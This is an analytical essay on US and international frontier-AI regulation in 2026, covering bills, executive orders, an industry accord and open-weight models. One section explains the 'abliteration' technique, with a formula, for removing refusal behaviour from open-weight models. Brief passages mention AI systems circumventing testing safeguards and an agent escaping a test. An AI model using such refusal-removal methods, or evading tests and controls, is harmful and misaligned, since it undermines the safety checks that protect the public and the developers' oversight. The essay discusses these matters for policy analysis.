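The most developed attempt at a compromise was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also have written existing federal AI programs into law.

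Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two sponsors had tried to give each side something it wanted, but many Democrats and safety advocates thought the audits weren't worth the loss of state laws.

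On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which was developed from the draft. Its five original co-sponsors include Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. The bill's requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports, risk-management frameworks and model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model and its limits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Roll Call reported in September that the bill would still override state laws on AI development for three years.

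Trahan wants the Commerce Department, not the national security agencies, to oversee AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it". She also said the bill should be "just the start", and Amodei made a similar remark about the Accord two weeks later. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has cited her work as an example of what his party is doing on AI.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Safety advocates had expected a strong bill because Amodei had asked for binding rules more insistently than any other signatory, but many of them thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

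Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

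The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and cost little. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen before it could block the model responsible.

The court would also decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, but a company's lawyers could use the omission to argue against blocking the model.

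Evaluators would register with Commerce, could certify themselves, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Accord has the same weakness, but a law would make it worse in one respect, because companies could say their auditor was registered with the federal government.

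Commerce would have no power to set standards for evaluators or to decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. The draft would also override the main state laws on frontier AI, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get than it is today. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research, which the Accord leaves out.

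Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He also said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them. He defended the role of the courts, saying the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse".

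Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse and to want a judge between itself and the government. In February the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge blocked the label on the grounds that it was retaliation for protected speech, PPC Land reported.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the risk of abuse seriously but thought the draft had the order of events wrong. Some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. A law could allow this and still protect companies, for instance by letting Commerce suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge to approve anything longer. That seems to address both abuse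 and irreversible mistakes better than the leaked text does.

### The bills beside the Accord

| | The Accord | Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator chosen by the company | A federal board sees models 45 days before release | Independent audits, with standards and licenses for evaluators | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
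| Disclosure | None required | Incident reports within 30 days or 72 hours | Public safety frameworks, model cards and incident reports | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| Enforcement | No penalty | Standards that the government can enforce | Legal duties overseen by Commerce | Legal duties. Anthropic's June proposal included fines |
| Power to stop a release | None stated | Would depend on the board's standards | Fewer obstacles than in Anthropic's draft, on Hashim's account | Commerce must win a court order |
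| State laws | Not mentioned | Apparently left in place | Overridden for three years | Overridden, though Anthropic is revising this part |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to a legal version of the Accord, since it also relies on outside auditors. It would fill two of the Accord's largest gaps by requiring public documents and setting standards for auditors. Warner's bill relies more on a government body that examines the models directly.

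If Congress overrode SB 53 with national rules that covered more but set fines below California's $1 million per violation, companies would have less incentive to comply than they do now.

Lieu and Moran's bill goes further than these, as it would let a federal department order a shutdown. But the executive branch has already found a way to do something similar.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

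On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to let federal officials examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. According to Craig McDonogh, a consultant whom PPC Land cites, Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry and David Sacks.

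The order bars using these provisions to require a license or permit for new models, so a company can formally ignore them. The agencies had until about 1 August to design the framework, but in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The tests are also classified, so a start-up with a promising model might not know whether the framework covers it until an official contacts the company.

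Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Export law lets the department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign citizens in the United States. A company that sells a model online has customers all over the world and can't easily tell who is a foreign citizen, so an export ban can amount to a ban on the product. Anthropic had to withdraw two models, including Claude Fable 5, which it had launched only three days earlier, and couldn't offer them again until 1 July.

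### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration's third lever is the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter reported that Trump announced the group on 4 October. Only Congress can create a regulator with power over private companies, so the group itself has no legal authority over AI developers, but its members do. The FTC chair can investigate a company for deceiving customers, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

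The force's main public achievement so far is getting the six companies to accept deadlines for the Accord. The arrangement is close to what Trahan wanted to avoid, because intelligence officials who don't publish their work are now responsible for much of the oversight.

### Licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the administration has created a licensing system without calling it one. According to the article, a company offers its model for review because the order asks it to. Officials may then request a delay or a limited release, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The company could refuse, but it knows that Commerce can use export controls against it, so it waits until officials are satisfied, much as it would if it needed a license.

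Trump made a similar point on 14 September when he argued that AI needed no new rules. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he posted.

The argument is persuasive about the largest companies, but it rests on only a few cases. Officials have forced one company to withdraw models, for less than three weeks. A company that cooperates may do so because it agrees with officials or wants to keep its government contracts. The system also seems to deal mostly with hacking and national security. It gives officials little reason to ask whether a company's board hears about failed controls, which is the sort of problem the Accord is supposed to fix.

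If this is licensing, companies bear most of the burdens but get few of the protections of a normal licensing law, which has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Mowshowitz thought the improvised blocking of Fable 5 had permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. He thought a formal procedure open to quick challenge in court would be much better. Cruz's wish for independent judges is a stronger objection to the June episode than to Warner's board, since Congress could at least have written a right of appeal into Warner's bill.

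McDonogh predicts that voluntary reviews will become expected, then standard, then mandatory, especially if a model that skipped one later causes harm. He also predicts that careful companies will take part while careless ones decline and face no consequences. The June episode makes the second prediction less certain, because nobody outside the government knows what would happen to a company that declined.

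### After the November elections

In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion over the following days, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Fear of regulation may have contributed, although AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

Johnson will no longer decide what reaches the House floor, and Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship, probably to Cantwell. Warner's bill, Kennedy's bill and the FRONTIER Act will each lapse unless the current Congress passes it before ending on 3 January. The sponsors of a lapsed bill would have to reintroduce it, but congressional leaders would be friendlier.

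Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a Congress that wants heavy-handed rules and a president who doesn't could produce a light law aimed at the core dangers. Londono works for the libertarian Cato Institute, which would welcome that result, but the reasoning about the veto is sound.

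Preemption of state laws is the most likely basis for a deal, because Trump and Cruz both want it and only Congress can provide it. Democrats could offer it in return for audits, public reports and real penalties. The White House's objection to a new rulemaking body would count against Warner's board, but less against a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which gives the work to an existing department. Trump might also find it harder to veto audits he has already praised in the Accord.

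Democrats have less reason than before to accept a weak bill. If talks fail, California's law stays in force, New York's takes effect, and other states can pass stronger ones. So a federal law in 2027 is possible but far from certain, and for now the states are the most likely source of new binding rules. State lawsuits and the FTC's investigation could impose some obligations, but only on the companies involved.

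From January, committee chairs from the new Democratic majority can subpoena companies for their evaluators' reports without Trump's signature, including the parts that the public versions leave out. They can also demand the June testing framework, although the administration may fight that in court. Since the Accord requires no public reports, a subpoena may be the quickest way for legislators to find out whether the audits are worth requiring by law.

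## Whether a pact among six American companies covers enough of the field

Congress can demand an evaluator's report only if one exists, and companies outside the Accord haven't promised to hire an evaluator. Those companies include Microsoft, Amazon, the smaller American developers and every developer based abroad.

Whether six companies are enough depends on the danger. All the models publicly known to have broken into other people's systems that summer came from companies that later signed, so the Accord covers most of the known accidents of that kind. It does far less about a criminal who downloads a capable model and runs it at home.

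### The companies that didn't sign

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch, but Stan reports that neither company signed. Zuckerberg had sent his draft round beforehand, so both companies probably had the chance to sign. Neither seems to have explained its decision publicly.

No other company seems to have joined since. The administration obtained its December deadlines from the same six, and no invitation to anyone else has become public. Microsoft and Amazon both made the 2023 voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, so they don't object to such promises in general.

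Both companies train their own models and also rent out other developers' models. A hospital can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, which runs on Amazon's computers. Amazon has told Bedrock customers that a model's developer can't see what they type. Anthropic promised in the Accord to monitor its models during deployment, but for these customers much of the monitoring is up to Amazon, which has promised nothing under the Accord. Amazon does look for abuse itself, and Anthropic could cover these customers by writing equivalent controls into its contract with Amazon.

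Most smaller American developers train nothing close to a frontier model, so leaving them out of the Accord does little harm for now, but its effects may still reach them. Nolan reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy that Washington kept its rules on frontier models private. They would have the same complaint about the Accord's January standards if the six companies don't publish them.

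The Chinese developers are a more serious omission. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba makes the Qwen family, many of which anyone can download. An American pact could have included them. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, was among the 16 companies that made the Seoul promises in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made safety promises through an industry alliance. Chinese law also requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment, though officials have used it largely to control political content. These companies do face checks, but an American customer would struggle to find out how good the checks are.

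### What happens to the checks after a download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most of a company's controls work because the company runs the model on its own computers. A filter examines each customer's request before the model answers, and a second filter may examine the answer. The company keeps a record. It can close the account of somebody who is planning an attack, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, it can withdraw it from everyone at once.

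None of this works once a user downloads the model and runs it independently. The filters are separate programs, which the user doesn't have to install. The company can't recall the copies and receives no records of their use, so its review team, evaluator and directors have nothing to examine, however good they are.

The model may still refuse dangerous requests, because its training taught it to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how easily a user can remove that habit. They gave 13 open-weight models a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave a direction, **r**, that tracked refusal. They then removed that direction from every activation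 **x**:

**x′** = **x** − (**r** · **x**) **r**, where **r** has a length of one.

The altered models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability. A user can make the same change permanent by editing the weights, without retraining the model. Hobbyists call this "abliteration".

For an open-weight model, the useful checks come before release. A developer can remove the refusals from its own model and test how much the result helps somebody make a pathogen. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to release the weights. The Accord doesn't specifically require any of these steps. That gap affects its own six members, because all of them except Anthropic seem to have released a model's weights.

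Open weights also have large benefits, some of them for safety. Arditi and colleagues could do their experiment only because they had access to the models' weights. A business that runs an open-weight model can keep its data on its own machines.

How much downloads weaken the Accord depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves.

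Suppose a signatory finds in January that its new model is very good at breaking into hospital software, and adds a filter that blocks such requests. If open-weight models were three months behind in that skill, anyone could download a similarly capable model around April and run it with no filter. The signatory's filter would still have given hospitals three months to repair their software, but the delay would help only if someone made the repairs.

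The gap could be wider or narrower for a particular dangerous skill than for general ability. Whatever the size of the gap, the Accord's internal checks apply to the leading companies' unreleased models, which are the most likely to cause another accident like the Hugging Face attack.

### Sacks, Trump and working with China

David Sacks has argued that signing a domestic accord now is better than waiting for an international agreement. He is clearly right about speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed one-page document in about a week, whereas governments began formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980, finished the text in 1992 and brought it into force in 1997.

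That is a good argument against waiting, but not against negotiating in the meantime. The two kinds of agreement require different people, so the companies can set up board committees while diplomats talk.

Trump goes further than Sacks, because he doesn't want any joint rules with China. On 29 September, hours before the lunch, he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because he thought it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report. Three days earlier he had said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

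A country that leads in AI has good reason not to share its model designs, but much less reason to avoid an agreement on incident reports or safety tests, which would reveal little about how to build a model.

Trump's own government seems to accept some of this. After Xi's visit, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) and *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. So Trump has rejected governing AI jointly with China, but not talking about it. It is doubtful whether the talks can lead to more. The headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

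Open-weight models are the best argument for an agreement between states. They should be tested before release, and the developer's own government is best placed to require it. Washington and Beijing can't order each other's companies, such as Meta and Moonshot, to test a model. But a criminal in either country can use a model from the other, so each government would gain if both required tests.

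Such a rule would also be unusually easy to verify. Inspectors normally need access to a company's computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests. A government would learn of a violation only after the model's release, too late to stop it, but would then know how much to trust the next promise.

### Three calls for countries to act

Three international proposals appeared that autumn, and all of them ask for more than the Accord does in at least some respects.

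On 21 September the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warned that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards. The European Commission and the leaders of 22 countries supported it, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. Its supporters wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Mandatory testing would apply to companies whether or not they had signed a pact, but the statement doesn't oblige any country to pass a law.

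The next day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a broader appeal in his final address to the General Assembly, urging leaders to enact guardrails on AI, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the most developed of the three and the easiest to compare with the Accord because companies signed it too. Participants agreed to it on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, and his office published the text that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

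Lists of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, some of which may have signed late, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

| | The Accord | The Paris Call |
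|---|---|---|
| Governments | The United States, through Trump's signature | Nine on the Dutch list, without the United States or China |
| Companies | Six, all American | Nine on the Dutch list, including Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face |
| Outside evaluation | An independent auditor or evaluator | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Public disclosure | None required | Capabilities, limitations and known risks |
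| Incidents | The company fixes the problem | Information sharing among companies and governments |
| Shutting a model down | Not mentioned | A way to shut down models within the developer's control |
| Directors | An independent board committee | "Independent oversight", with no particular body |
| Open weights | Not mentioned | Developers acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards |
| Dates | None in the text, but deadlines since December | None |

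Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in both Paris and Washington. Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington, and Amazon signed in neither place. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

The text of the Paris Call would fix several of the Accord's omissions. It explicitly covers internal use and commits governments to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. But it qualifies its main promise about evaluation three times. Developers will support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing anything. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the document lacked teeth, and it contains no shared limits on risk. The Accord's clause on evaluators is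 firmer and now has a date attached.

Even the Paris Call doesn't solve the problem of downloaded models. Its shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies. On abliteration, the developers only acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both release open weights, may have been unwilling to accept more.

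Unlike all of these, the European Union's AI Act is law. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so it can cover Moonshot and Alibaba as well as Microsoft and Amazon. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries "systemic risk", even if its weights are released. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require an outside auditor for every such model or a committee of directors, as the Accord does. The Commission may also find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese start-up that has no office in Europe and has only posted its weights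 online.

### How to tell whether the Accord reaches far enough

The strongest evidence that the Accord doesn't cover enough of the field would be a serious attack that investigators traced to an altered open-weight model, if the signatories' filters would have blocked the same request. If the attacker could have done just as well with a closed model, the attack wouldn't show that the Accord covers the wrong companies.

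A less obvious sign that the Accord covers too little would be a signatory holding back a model on its evaluator's advice, only for an equally dangerous model to become available for download before anyone had fixed the weaknesses it exploits. Researchers could watch for this by measuring how far downloadable models lag behind the signatories' models in hacking and in biology separately, instead of relying on general benchmarks. The Accord's limited reach would be much less worrying if the lag in those skills were a year than if it were three months.

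Microsoft and Amazon could also hire evaluators and follow the January standards without signing, in which case their absence from the accord wouldn't matter much.

If the next serious incidents again come from unreleased models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that would suggest the Accord covers the right companies, whatever the quality of its checks. But this evidence is biased toward companies whose incidents become public. Those four have admitted to incidents, often after outsiders noticed them first. A developer elsewhere might never tell anyone that its agent had escaped from a test, and would then appear to have a good safety record.
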